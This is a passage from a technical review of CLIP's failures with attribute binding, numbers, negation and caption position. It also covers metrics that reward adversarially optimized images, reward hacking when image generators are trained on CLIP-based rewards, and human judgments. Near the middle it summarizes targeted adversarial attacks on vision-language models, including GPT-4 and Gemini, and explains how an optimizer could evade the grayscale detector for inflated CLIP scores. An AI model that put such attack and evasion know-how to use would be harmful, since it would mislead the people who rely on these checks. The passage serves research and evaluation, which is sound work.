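A target caption affects the optimized image only through its embedding. If two captions score nearly the same with every image, gradient ascent will produce much the same image for both, even if they mean different things. CLIP often gives nearly the same score to captions that use the same words in a different order, or that differ only in a number or a word such as "no".

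### Red cubes and blue spheres

Take the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" ($c_1$) and "a blue cube and a red sphere" ($c_2$). Suppose that the text encoder just added up one vector per word and rescaled the sum to length 1. The two captions contain the same words, so their embeddings would be identical, and for every picture $x$

$$s_1(x) = s_2(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla s_1(x) = \nabla s_2(x).$$

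An optimizer starting from the same photograph would take the same steps for both captions. The final picture could contain red, blue, a cube and a sphere, but the caption would not affect which shape was red.

Researchers call such an encoder a bag of words. It lacks binding, the ability to match each attribute to the right object. Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in 2023 that CLIP often behaves this way. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed it on computer-generated pictures of two coloured shapes or two coloured animals. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model scored 58% on the shapes and 50% and 53% on two sets of animals.

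Three older tests ask for similar distinctions in photographs. Winoground, from 2022, matches two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score for each picture, so it could only guess. ARO, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, swaps attributes or relations in a caption, or shuffles its words. Some of the resulting captions are nonsense, such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man", and a model could learn to reject these without using the picture.

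SugarCrepe, from 2023, avoids this problem by using wrong captions that are fluent and plausible. They add something to the correct caption, replace part of it, or swap two of its parts. In tests by Koishigarina and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-B/32 was less accurate when the wrong caption rearranged the same words than when it introduced new ones. It chose correctly 62% of the time for swaps, compared with 73% for additions and 80% for replacements.

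SigLIP's different loss did not solve the problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on ARO's attribute questions, where guessing would give 50%, of 48.4% for SigLIP and 61.3% for CLIP's ViT-B/32.

### Binding within each encoder

Scores near chance could mean that the embeddings don't record which colour goes with which object, or that the image and text encoders record it in different ways that cosine similarity can't match. To distinguish these, Koishigarina and colleagues examined each encoder separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of an embedding's numbers. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another that of the sphere, and so on. They tested the probes on combinations of two coloured objects that did not occur in the training data.

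With ViT-L/14, the probes named the right colour for 96% of the shapes from the image embedding and for all of them from the text embedding. The paper compares this with 12% for guessing among eight colours. Both results are also far above a stricter and more informative baseline of about 56%, which is what a probe would score on a perfect bag of words. Such an embedding would reveal which colours are present but not which object has which, so the probe would be right in the one case out of eight where both objects have the same colour, and in half of the rest (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2).

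As the number of objects rose from two to ten, accuracy stayed above 80% for text but fell from about 90% to around 60% for images. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that images are harder because the encoder has to separate objects whose pixels overlap, while text already keeps objects in separate words.

A visual search test supports the claim for images. The team rendered scenes full of green spheres and red cubes and added a single red sphere to half of them. Every scene already had red objects and spheres, so only the combination was new. A linear classifier trained on the image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. When the team compared the same embeddings with two captions, only one of which mentioned the red sphere, accuracy stayed at chance.

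The encoders therefore record the binding, but the cosine between them hardly uses it. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image encoder stores the arrangement of colours along a direction $u$, adding $+0.2u$ for a red cube with a blue sphere and $-0.2u$ for the reverse. The text encoder does the same along a direction $v$. The arrangement then contributes

$$\pm\,0.2 \times 0.2 \times (u\cdot v)$$

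to the score, with a plus sign for matching pairs and a minus sign for mismatched ones. If $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, the contribution is zero for every pair, although both embeddings contain the information. If they point the same way, the right caption leads by 0.08. At CLIP's logit scale of 100, that gives it a probability of 99.97%.

The measured directions were closer to the first case, with cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20 between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes.

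This means an optimizer gets different gradients for the two captions, whereas a perfect bag of words would give it identical ones. But the difference mostly reflects how the text encoder represents the arrangement, which has little to do with how the image encoder represents a red cube. An optimizer could probably make one caption score higher than the other without giving the shapes the right colours.

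### A linear correction and its costs

If the two encoders store binding along different directions, rotating or stretching one space might line them up. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this with LABCLIP, which multiplies each text embedding by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image:

$$\big\langle f(x),\, A\,g(c)\big\rangle.$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it with the usual contrastive loss while both encoders stay fixed. Each batch also includes a wrong version of every caption, for example with the colours swapped. For ViT-L/14, the matrix has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in the full model.

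This correction raised accuracy at choosing between correct and swapped captions from 58% to 95% for the shapes, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% for the animals. The cosine between the image and text probes' weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. The correction is too simple to have created information about binding, so the encoders must already have contained it.

On photographs the gains were smaller. The table compares CLIP's ViT-B/32 with two versions of LABCLIP, one trained without the altered captions, and with NegCLIP, for which Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on shuffled captions:

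| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP, ordinary captions only | LABCLIP, with shuffled captions | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, word order (MSCOCO) | 48% | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe, added | 73% | 83% | 81% | 87% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 80% | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |

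LABCLIP also improved on SugarCrepe when trained without the altered captions, so some of its improvement there doesn't depend on them. The large gains on ARO's relations and word order did require the altered captions, and may partly reflect that LABCLIP was trained on shuffled captions much like the wrong answers in the test.

The correction also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46% when the team trained the matrix on MSCOCO and to 51% when it used a larger collection of web captions. Better binding did not carry over to spatial relations. Accuracy on spatial questions about the What'sUp photographs stayed at 31%. It reached 54% only after the team trained the matrix on half of that dataset and tested it on the other half.

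These experiments tested matching, not image editing. A matrix that aligns the two records should also give an optimizer a gradient towards the right arrangement of colours, but that remains to be shown.

### Numbers

Number words pose a different problem, because the image encoder may capture little about how many objects a picture shows. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested nine CLIP models with 25 number words from zero to a hundred and pictures of randomly placed circles.

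They first compared each number word with "fewer" and "more". If the text embeddings represented quantity, similarity to "fewer" should fall as the numbers grow and similarity to "more" should rise. Instead, both similarities rose and fell irregularly, with similar peaks in all nine models, and "zero" was the number word most similar to both "fewer" and "more". This is weak evidence about counting, because "fewer" and "more" compare two quantities rather than name one.

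The circles are more relevant. In most of the models, pictures with different numbers of circles had embeddings close to one another. The bound that limits score changes in FARE also means that any caption must have similar scores with two images whose embeddings are close. When optimizing for "five circles", adding a fifth circle to a picture of four would therefore raise the score very little. The two ViT-L models separated the pictures better, but the pictures' similarities to "fewer" and "more" still followed the same trend, so the separation didn't match the meanings of the words.

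Zhang and colleagues call their research preliminary. They report similarities but no accuracy figures, and they don't test whether a picture of five objects scores higher with "five" than with "four". In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder, mostly drew seven pandas when asked for five. This fits their finding, but the image generator, rather than the text encoder, could have introduced the error.

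### "No" and "not"

A caption that says what is absent can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of 79,000 test examples. In one of its tasks, a model chooses among four captions, which may say that something is present, that something is absent, or both. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best original CLIP result was 39%, on MSCOCO photographs.

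The average combines very different results for different kinds of caption. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption said what the picture contained, but only 3% of the time when it said what the picture lacked. For a picture of a cat, models often chose a caption such as "This image does not include a cat". The word "cat" matches the picture, and "not" doesn't lower the score enough to rule the caption out. Larger models, with up to 632 million parameters in the image encoder, did no better.

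By the same logic, an optimizer given "a street with no cars" may well add cars. It would be safer to subtract the picture's similarity to "cars", as Fort and Whitaker did with visible text.

NegBench's other task is to find a photograph from a caption that also mentions something absent. Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, report how often the right MSCOCO photograph came first:

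| Encoder | Original caption | With a negated object | With a negated object, using SpaceVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 29.8% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| AIMV2 | 41.0% | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.4% | 32.0% | 43.3% |

The newer SigLIP 2 found more photographs than CLIP but lost more than twice as much accuracy when the caption included a negation. SpaceVLM, which corrects for negation without retraining the encoders, removed the loss. It uses a language model to split a caption such as "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat", then moves the embedding of "a dog" away from that of "a cat".

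This table can't show that the correction uses the negation. The test adds a statement about an absent object to an ordinary caption, so a program that deleted the statement would also recover roughly the original accuracy. The four-way choice is a better test of whether a model represents absence.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, also point out that several photographs can fit the same caption, but the benchmark accepts only one. They instead had a large vision-language model judge whether the top result showed what the caption describes and whether it contained the object that should be absent. For CLIP, 47.2% of the top results fitted the description, and 40.3% also left out the unwanted object. So about 85% of the relevant pictures CLIP found satisfied the negation. The figure was only slightly higher for NegCLIP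 (86%) and for a CLIP model fine-tuned on negated captions (88%), so the models differ on this task mostly in how often they find relevant pictures. The 85% isn't evidence that CLIP understands negation, because many relevant pictures would lack the unwanted object anyway.

As with binding, the encoder holds some of the information about negation. Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on intermediate values from the text encoder, and it distinguished captions from their negated versions at least 99% of the time. The classifier may only detect a word like "no", not what that word applies to. Even so, shifting the encoder's values in the classifier's direction raised the share of correct top results on 900 short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%. The model fine-tuned on negated captions reached 53.1% and did slightly better according to two other judges, so the methods were about equal.

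### The beginning of a caption

The position of a detail in a caption affects CLIP's score, so the text encoder does not treat the caption entirely as a bag of words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) took the first two sentences of each of a set of detailed photo descriptions and put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. The copies add no information, but all four models tested became less accurate at matching pictures and texts. The drop was particularly large for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even with one or two copies.

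Swapping the two sentences also lowered accuracy in every model, by as much as 8.5 points for SigLIP 2. For both SigLIP models, the swap cancelled the gain from adding the second sentence. The first sentence in these descriptions is usually a summary, so the swap moves the most useful information further back.

Models made for longer texts have the same weakness. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long captions, lost 9.7 points when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences, and 17.1 when they removed the first. The larger drop is partly due to lost information, but the swap removed none. They attribute the bias to training on short captions and, for Long-CLIP, to long captions that open with a summary. If the first sentence is enough to identify the right picture, the model gains little in training from using the rest.

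Swapping two sentences in a caption can change the score even when the meaning stays the same. The score can also change very little when two colours are swapped, although the caption then describes a different image. Details near the end of a long target caption probably have little influence on the optimized picture.

### Captions, loss or geometry

Researchers disagree about why these failures occur, but one explanation is the training data. Web captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites Park and colleagues, who found negations in at most 0.7% of pretraining captions. Sammani and colleagues add that a batch rarely contains two captions with the same content in a different arrangement. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cube and a sphere, an encoder can pick the right caption without encoding which object is red.

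Others think more data won't be enough. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the failure with negation comes from how training defines and compares the relation between images and texts. Results from Alhamoud and colleagues give this some support. On MSCOCO, fine-tuning CLIP on captions with negations raised accuracy on the four-way choice from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the same pictures with their ordinary captions lowered it to 34.7%. Adding a second loss to the negation training, which makes the model choose between one correct caption and three closely related wrong ones, raised accuracy to 54.4%.

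These two explanations overlap. The added loss has the same form as CLIP's own, except that it compares four similar captions instead of thousands of mostly unrelated ones. The important factor seems to be which wrong captions the model has to reject. LABCLIP's results support this. On the pictures of coloured shapes, the version trained without swapped captions did as well as the full version, at 95%. There are only 192 combinations of two coloured shapes, so a batch already contains many nearly correct captions. On ordinary captions of photographs, where nearly correct captions are rare, the same training made the model worse at word order than before.

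The most radical explanation is that a single cosine can't capture all of a caption's meaning. Kang and colleagues list four things a CLIP-like space should represent: which objects are present, which attributes belong to them, where they are, and what is absent. They claim in the abstract that no such space can represent any two of these at once, but they argue only that representing objects correctly rules out each of the other three.

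For binding, the argument has two steps. A picture of two objects should be similar to both and dissimilar to everything else, and the embedding that does this best is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1. A colour should then shift an object's embedding a little towards the colour word. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, this gives

$$(1-\delta)\big(f(\text{cube})+f(\text{sphere})\big) + p\,g(\text{red}) + q\,g(\text{blue}),$$

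apart from rescaling, where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. The picture with the colours swapped gives the same sum, so no caption can tell them apart.

This shows that embeddings built exactly this way can't represent binding, but the stated requirements can be met by other embeddings. Under those requirements, a picture only has to be more similar to the objects it contains than to others, so its embedding doesn't have to be the best possible sum. It can include a small extra component that differs between a red cube and a blue one, and the probes found such a difference in real embeddings. LABCLIP also contradicts the paper's claim that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't help, since it still compares one vector per picture with one vector per caption.

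The argument that CLIP cannot represent negation has similar gaps. Kang and colleagues derive that the embedding of "not x" must be the opposite of the embedding of "x". Two negated captions would then be only as similar to each other as the original two, but they require the negated captions to be more similar. That requirement is about the similarity between two texts, which is not used to score an image.

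Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also try to prove that no single vector can separate pictures without cats from pictures with cats. Their proof shows only that the score dividing the two groups can't be positive. A vector pointing away from cats could score cat pictures at −0.8 and all others at about 0, which would separate them well. Their own method, SpaceVLM, reduces each negated caption to one vector and compares it with the image using an ordinary dot product.

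A single vector may still have too little room for everything in a complex scene. Kang and colleagues' alternative keeps all the patch vectors and all the word vectors, computes the cosine for every pair, and trains a small network to read the resulting map. The results in percent, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the base model, are:

| Model | Attributes (ARO) | Spatial relations (What'sUp) | Negation (NegBench, MSCOCO) |
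|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.8 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| SigLIP | 48.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| Cosine maps, trained on MSCOCO | 68.1 | 63.7 | 48.6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The gain was largest for spatial relations, which fits with the fact that pooling discards information about location. But the maps did worse at naming a single object. Accuracy on a collection of flower photographs fell from 67.7% to 43.7%.

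The successes with a single vector come from datasets with only a few shapes or animals in eight colours, where every pairing of colour and object also occurred in training. In a stricter version of the shapes test, some pairings, such as a brown cube, never appeared in training. LABCLIP scored 1.29% on it and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. Koishigarina and colleagues attribute these low scores to the reduced variety of the training data. It is still unknown whether a single vector could bind attributes that never appeared together in training.

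## Measuring an edit with the score it was optimized for

Papers on image editing often cite a high CLIP similarity as evidence that an edit worked. If the method maximized that same similarity, a high value shows only that the optimizer did its job. To see why, split the score into a part $m(x)$ that comes from what the picture visibly shows and a remainder $e(x)$:

$$s(x) = m(x) + e(x), \qquad \Delta s = \Delta m + \Delta e.$$

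An optimizer raises whichever part of the score is easier to raise, and the final score gives only the sum. In the ImageBind experiment, the visible content stayed the same, so almost all of the increase in similarity came from $e$.

*GLIDE* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's image generator of that name, tested this with human raters. CLIP guidance, which follows the gradient of a CLIP model while the picture forms, raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. The team suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, so they showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic or fitted the caption better. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, as used in chess:

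| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

On the standard Elo scale, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 62% of comparisons on matching the caption and 71% on realism. The CLIP score had wrongly ranked CLIP guidance higher. But CLIP guidance clearly beat no guidance on matching the caption, so part of its higher score reflected a real improvement.

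### CLIPScore and human ratings

The usual form of the metric comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(f(x),g(c)),\,0\big).$$

The observed cosines ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, and multiplying them by 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The score can exceed 1, however. An optimized cosine of 0.60 becomes 1.50, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the upper limit as 2.5.

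Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions written by people or captioning systems. They compared it with human judgments, partly using Kendall's τ, which is 100 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree no more than chance:

| Test | CLIPScore | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of captions, Flickr8K (τ) | 51.2 | 50.1, best earlier metric |
| Ratings of captions, Composite (τ) | 53.8 | 52.4, best earlier metric |
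| Finding the caption with one wrong noun phrase | 87.2% | about 92%, people on a similar task |
| Better of two captions, 250 unpublished photographs | 86% | 93%, agreement among people |
| Better of two news captions | 65% | 93%, a metric that uses a reference caption |
| More engaging of two captions | 57% | 57%, judging by length alone |

CLIPScore did well on literal descriptions, especially since it needs no human-written reference caption. It was much better at rejecting wrong captions than at comparing correct ones. When one of two human captions was wrong, it agreed with people 99.3% of the time, but when both were correct, it agreed only 56.5% of the time.

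Nobody had altered the pictures in these tests to raise the score, so the tests support using CLIPScore on ordinary pictures but provide little evidence about using it on optimized ones. The pairwise tests also compare two captions for one picture, whereas someone evaluating an edit usually compares two pictures for one caption.

### One picture for ten captions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, set out to produce pictures with misleading scores. They built on work by Matthias Freiberger and colleagues, who had optimized single images to score highly with many captions at once. For $N$ captions $c_i$, FoCLIP minimizes

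$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x,c_i) \;+\; \alpha\operatorname{Var}_i\big[s(x,c_i)\big] \;+\; \beta\operatorname{mean}_p\big[\max(x_p-u,0)+\max(l-x_p,0)\big].$$

The first term raises the average CLIP similarity. The variance term keeps the optimizer from matching a few captions very well and the others poorly. The last term penalizes pixel values below $l$ or above $u$. It doesn't depend on the source image, so it isn't a perturbation budget.

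The team started from a picture of sunflowers and optimized for the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The average cosine reached nearly 0.66, and the highest, for the *Mona Lisa*, was 0.709. The paper calls these CLIPscores, but they are plain cosines. On the scale of Hessel and colleagues, 0.66 would be 1.65. The paper also reports average rises of 42.7% for the artworks and 27.3% for sets of 25 to 100 ImageNet categories. A 42.7% rise from an ordinary match of 0.30 would give only 0.43, so the figure is probably a difference of 0.427 in the cosine.

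One picture can score so highly with ten captions because their embeddings are close together. The average score equals the dot product of the image embedding with the average text embedding, so it can't exceed that average's length:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x,c_i) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average cosine between two different captions. With ten captions at right angles, the limit would be 0.32. An average of 0.66 requires $\bar\rho$ to be at least 0.37, which is plausible because text embeddings occupy a narrow region. By moving the image embedding towards that region, the optimizer improves the match with all ten captions at once, whatever the picture shows.

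Chen, Wang and colleagues say their method preserves visual quality, but they judged this from examples. In their search for the best pixel range, the clearest picture scored only 0.32.

### Detecting optimized pictures in grayscale

Converting the optimized pictures to grayscale lowered their CLIP scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. From typical starting scores of 0.66 for an optimized picture and 0.30 for an original, these drops would leave them at about 0.24 and 0.27.

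Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies too heavily on colour, but if so, the originals should have lost more. A likelier reason is that gradient ascent adjusts each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, while grayscale conversion replaces all three with one weighted average. If the score's slopes for the three colours are equally large but have random signs, only a third of the gain should remain after conversion, by a first-order estimate.

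The detector measures the average change in score,

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s(x,c_i)-s(\text{Gray}(x),c_i)\big|,$$

and flags a high-scoring picture if both $D$ and $D/s$ exceed set thresholds. For the typical values above, $D$ is about 0.42 for the optimized picture and 0.03 for the ordinary one.

The paper tested the detector on photographs from 25 ImageNet categories, each paired with a version optimized for its own category. The detector therefore had to find inflated scores on pictures that did show what the caption named. The paper reports 91% accuracy in its abstract but 91% precision in its results section, meaning that 91% of the flagged pictures were optimized. Precision doesn't measure how many optimized pictures the detector missed. It also depends on the share of pictures that are optimized, which was half in this test. If only one picture in 100 were optimized,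 the same error rates would give a precision of about 9%. The team also tuned the thresholds on the evaluation pictures, so the detector would probably do worse on new ones.

The paper argues that an attacker who knows about the detector faces conflicting goals, because raising the score also tends to raise $D$. It doesn't test this, and the conflict seems avoidable. An optimizer can change each pixel's red, green and blue values by the same amount, and grayscale conversion then leaves the perturbation intact. If we assume random signs, this restriction keeps half of the first-order gain. If the source is a black-and-white photograph, the altered picture is identical to its grayscale version, so $D$ is exactly zero however high the score is. The detector may catch pictures whose makers didn't know about it, but it would probably fail against an optimizer that includes the grayscale score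 in its objective.

### Grading what another model says

Another common way to grade an altered picture is to have a vision-language model describe it and compare the description with the target caption. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* for an attack on the projector, the module that passes the image encoder's output to the language model. The projector in their surrogate model condenses a picture into 32 vectors, and the optimizer brings these closer to the target caption.

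The team altered 1,000 photographs with a budget of 8/255. Five CLIP text encoders then measured the similarity between each description and the target caption, and GPT-4 judged separately whether the attack had fully succeeded:

| Model describing the picture | Text similarity, unaltered | Text similarity, altered | Success according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.476 | 0.827 | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.491 | 0.806 | 75% |
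| MiniGPT-4 | 0.405 | 0.751 | 87% |
| LLaVA | 0.447 | 0.708 | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.430 | 0.630 | 40% |

This grading avoids the most direct circularity because the text encoders receive only words. Noise in the picture can raise the similarity only by changing what the model writes. The large increases show that the descriptions moved closer to the targets.

However, the average doesn't measure how often an attack succeeded. Attacks on MiniGPT-4 had a lower text similarity than attacks on InstructBLIP but a higher success rate. On LLaVA, AttackVLM's caption matching had a higher text similarity than two attacks adapted from image classification (0.667 against 0.658 and 0.651) but a lower success rate (37.6% against 40.2% and 39.0%). The text encoders also introduce errors, such as weak binding, so a description with the right objects but the wrong relations can score well. M-Attack's keyword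 counts measure more directly how much of the target a description contains.

The models in the table aren't fully independent of the optimization either, because for each one the team used a surrogate with the same image encoder. The team ran a more independent test on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, in which the attack had to change the answer to one question about a picture without affecting the answer to an unrelated question. Two versions of the attack produced the target answer 15.0% and 16.6% of the time on GPT-4, and 10.6% and 8.2% on Gemini. Both models still answered more than 91% of the unrelated questions correctly.

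### Training a generator on a CLIP-based reward

The same problem occurs when researchers train an image generator on a CLIP-based score. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes pictures for many prompts, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses plain CLIP cosine similarity as one of its rewards. Two other common rewards, PickScore and HPSv2, are CLIP models that researchers fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

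Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro on HPSv2. GPT-4o graded the pictures:

| Generator | Aesthetics | Realism | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 0.653 | 0.475 | 0.416 |
| 1 billion parameters, before | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.242 |
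| 1 billion parameters, after | 0.612 | 0.452 | 0.296 |

The larger generator's pictures became more attractive but less realistic, and matched the prompts slightly less well. The smaller generator improved on all three measures, perhaps because its pictures were so poor at first that even a flawed reward could improve them. With longer training on HPSv2, the smaller generator's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.

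The team also collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had visible faults, such as duplicated limbs or distorted objects. HPSv2 scored the picture without faults higher in 108 pairs, barely more than chance. This reward therefore barely penalizes such faults during training. When the team added a reward for pictures without faults, the larger generator's realism rose to 0.661.

GPT-4o's grades are only a substitute for human preference. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) includes human ratings for two training methods that used PickScore. Both raised it by nearly the same amount, from 21.70 to 22.82 with Flow-GRPO and to 22.78 with the paper's own method, which adds a reward for resembling reference pictures. But people judged the second method's pictures to be higher quality 70% of the time. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), PickScore served as a separate check on a different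 reward. The two rose together early in training, but later PickScore stalled or fell. The generator began to add people that the prompts hadn't mentioned and to drift towards an anime style. These results show that reward does not always track quality, but none of them measures human preference throughout a training run, which would be the most direct test.

Replacing CLIP helps only partly. *HPSv3* (2025) introduces a reward built on a vision-language model and reports less reward hacking than with PickScore or HPSv2. But in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), training on HPSv3 mostly raised the win rate as judged by HPSv3 and lowered it as judged by Gemini. For one black-and-white picture prompt, HPSv3 gave a colour picture the higher score.

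*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) instead scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with desirable words added and one with undesirable words added, and uses the two scores as opposing rewards. A bias that raises the score for every prompt then largely cancels out. Fort and Whitaker's penalty for visible text works in a similar way, and both methods require someone to know which flaw to name.

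### Checks outside the optimization

Metrics that look independent can share an encoder. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) trains generators on an aesthetic score or HPSv2, then uses HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward to check whether the images still match their prompts. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore as built on CLIP. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text model. If the errors of three metrics had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the metrics would reduce the error variance by only 13%.

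VQAScore replaces the cosine with a question. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) defines it as the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c) = P\big(\text{"yes"} \mid x,\ \text{"Does this figure show } c\text{?"}\big).$$

A question-answering model can relate the words of the question to different parts of the picture, so it may detect a wrong relation that a comparison of two pooled vectors misses. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, VQAScore did not rise steadily as the HPSv2 reward increased, which would have been a useful warning. But many question-answering models, including LLaVA, contain a CLIP image encoder, so a perturbation computed using CLIP can change their answers too.

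| Check | What it can catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different image-text encoder | patterns specific to the optimized encoder | patterns that transfer, wrong binding, misleading written words |
| An image-only encoder such as DINO | pictures that match in CLIP's space but look different | whether a caption is true, since it has no text encoder |
| VQAScore | missing objects, some wrong attributes and relations | errors inherited from its image encoder |
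| A description by another model | source content that is still there, a target that never appeared | small details, errors inherited from its image encoder |
| An object detector | missing or misplaced objects | style, distorted shapes |
| Human raters | noise that changes only a model's answer, unnatural shapes | faint changes, details they aren't asked about |

Object detectors share fewer errors with CLIP, but they can be too coarse to distinguish a faulty picture from a correct one. A detector-based reward gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs collected by Hong and colleagues.

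Human ratings depend on the question raters are asked. In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 people compared pictures for 100 prompts and preferred the generator trained on the newer reward 77.5% of the time. They had to choose the picture that both fitted the prompt better and looked better, so the result can't separate fit from appearance. GLIDE's raters judged them separately. For an edit, people should say what the picture shows before they see the target caption, since the caption may suggest the answer. A second question about something the edit should have left alone, as in the test by Cao and colleagues, would show what else changed.

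CLIP similarity is still worth reporting because it shows how far the optimization got. It is more informative alongside the scores for the source image and a real picture of the target.

The independent checks also must not be used to select results. *GLIDE* shows pictures from OpenAI's earlier generator DALL-E that CLIP had ranked best out of 256 attempts. Selecting this way is a weak form of optimization, even though it changes no pixels. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If real differences in content and errors in the score contribute equally to the variation, about half of that lead is error.

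## Where people and the score agree and disagree

Researchers need to ask people questions with countable answers to compare CLIP similarity with the meaning a person would assign to a picture. They can ask people to describe a picture freely, choose between captions, or say which pictures are most alike. The choice of task matters because the same altered picture can seem to fool people in one task and have no effect on them in another.

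### Asking people what a picture shows

Asking viewers to describe an image in their own words is the strictest test of semantic manipulation. If they name the target without having seen the caption, something in the image must have suggested it. But free descriptions are hard to score and miss weak influences, because someone who sees a dog with a faint hint of a cat will just write "dog".

A forced choice makes people pick from a fixed list of answers. *LAION-C* (2025) used this format with 19 people, who sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, much as a network does in a classification test. A forced choice can reveal weak influences, but it can also exaggerate them, because people have to answer even when they see none of the options.

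Researchers disagree about how well people can predict a network's label for a picture made to fool it. Some of these pictures look like television static. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement was weak and varied widely across people and pictures. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and similar cues. For example, a person might pick "lemon" for a yellow texture because the other options are "ship" and "elephant", without seeing a lemon in it. Agreement fell to near chance when Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options.

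Similarity judgments avoid captions altogether. For an odd-one-out task with three pictures, as in THINGS, researchers get an encoder's answer by computing the similarity $s$ of each pair. The probability that picture $k$ is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two, $i$ and $j$, are:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

This shows how people group things, but not what they would call them. The grouping can also change with the context. Given a red apple, a green apple and a red car, someone thinking about food would pick the car as the odd one out, while someone thinking about colour would pick the green apple. A fixed embedding gives the same three similarities in both cases. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) therefore makes the similarities depend on an added context picture.

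### Small perturbations and human choices

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations that fool neural networks also influence people. They optimized the images on groups of image classifiers, not CLIP, so the results apply to CLIP only by analogy.

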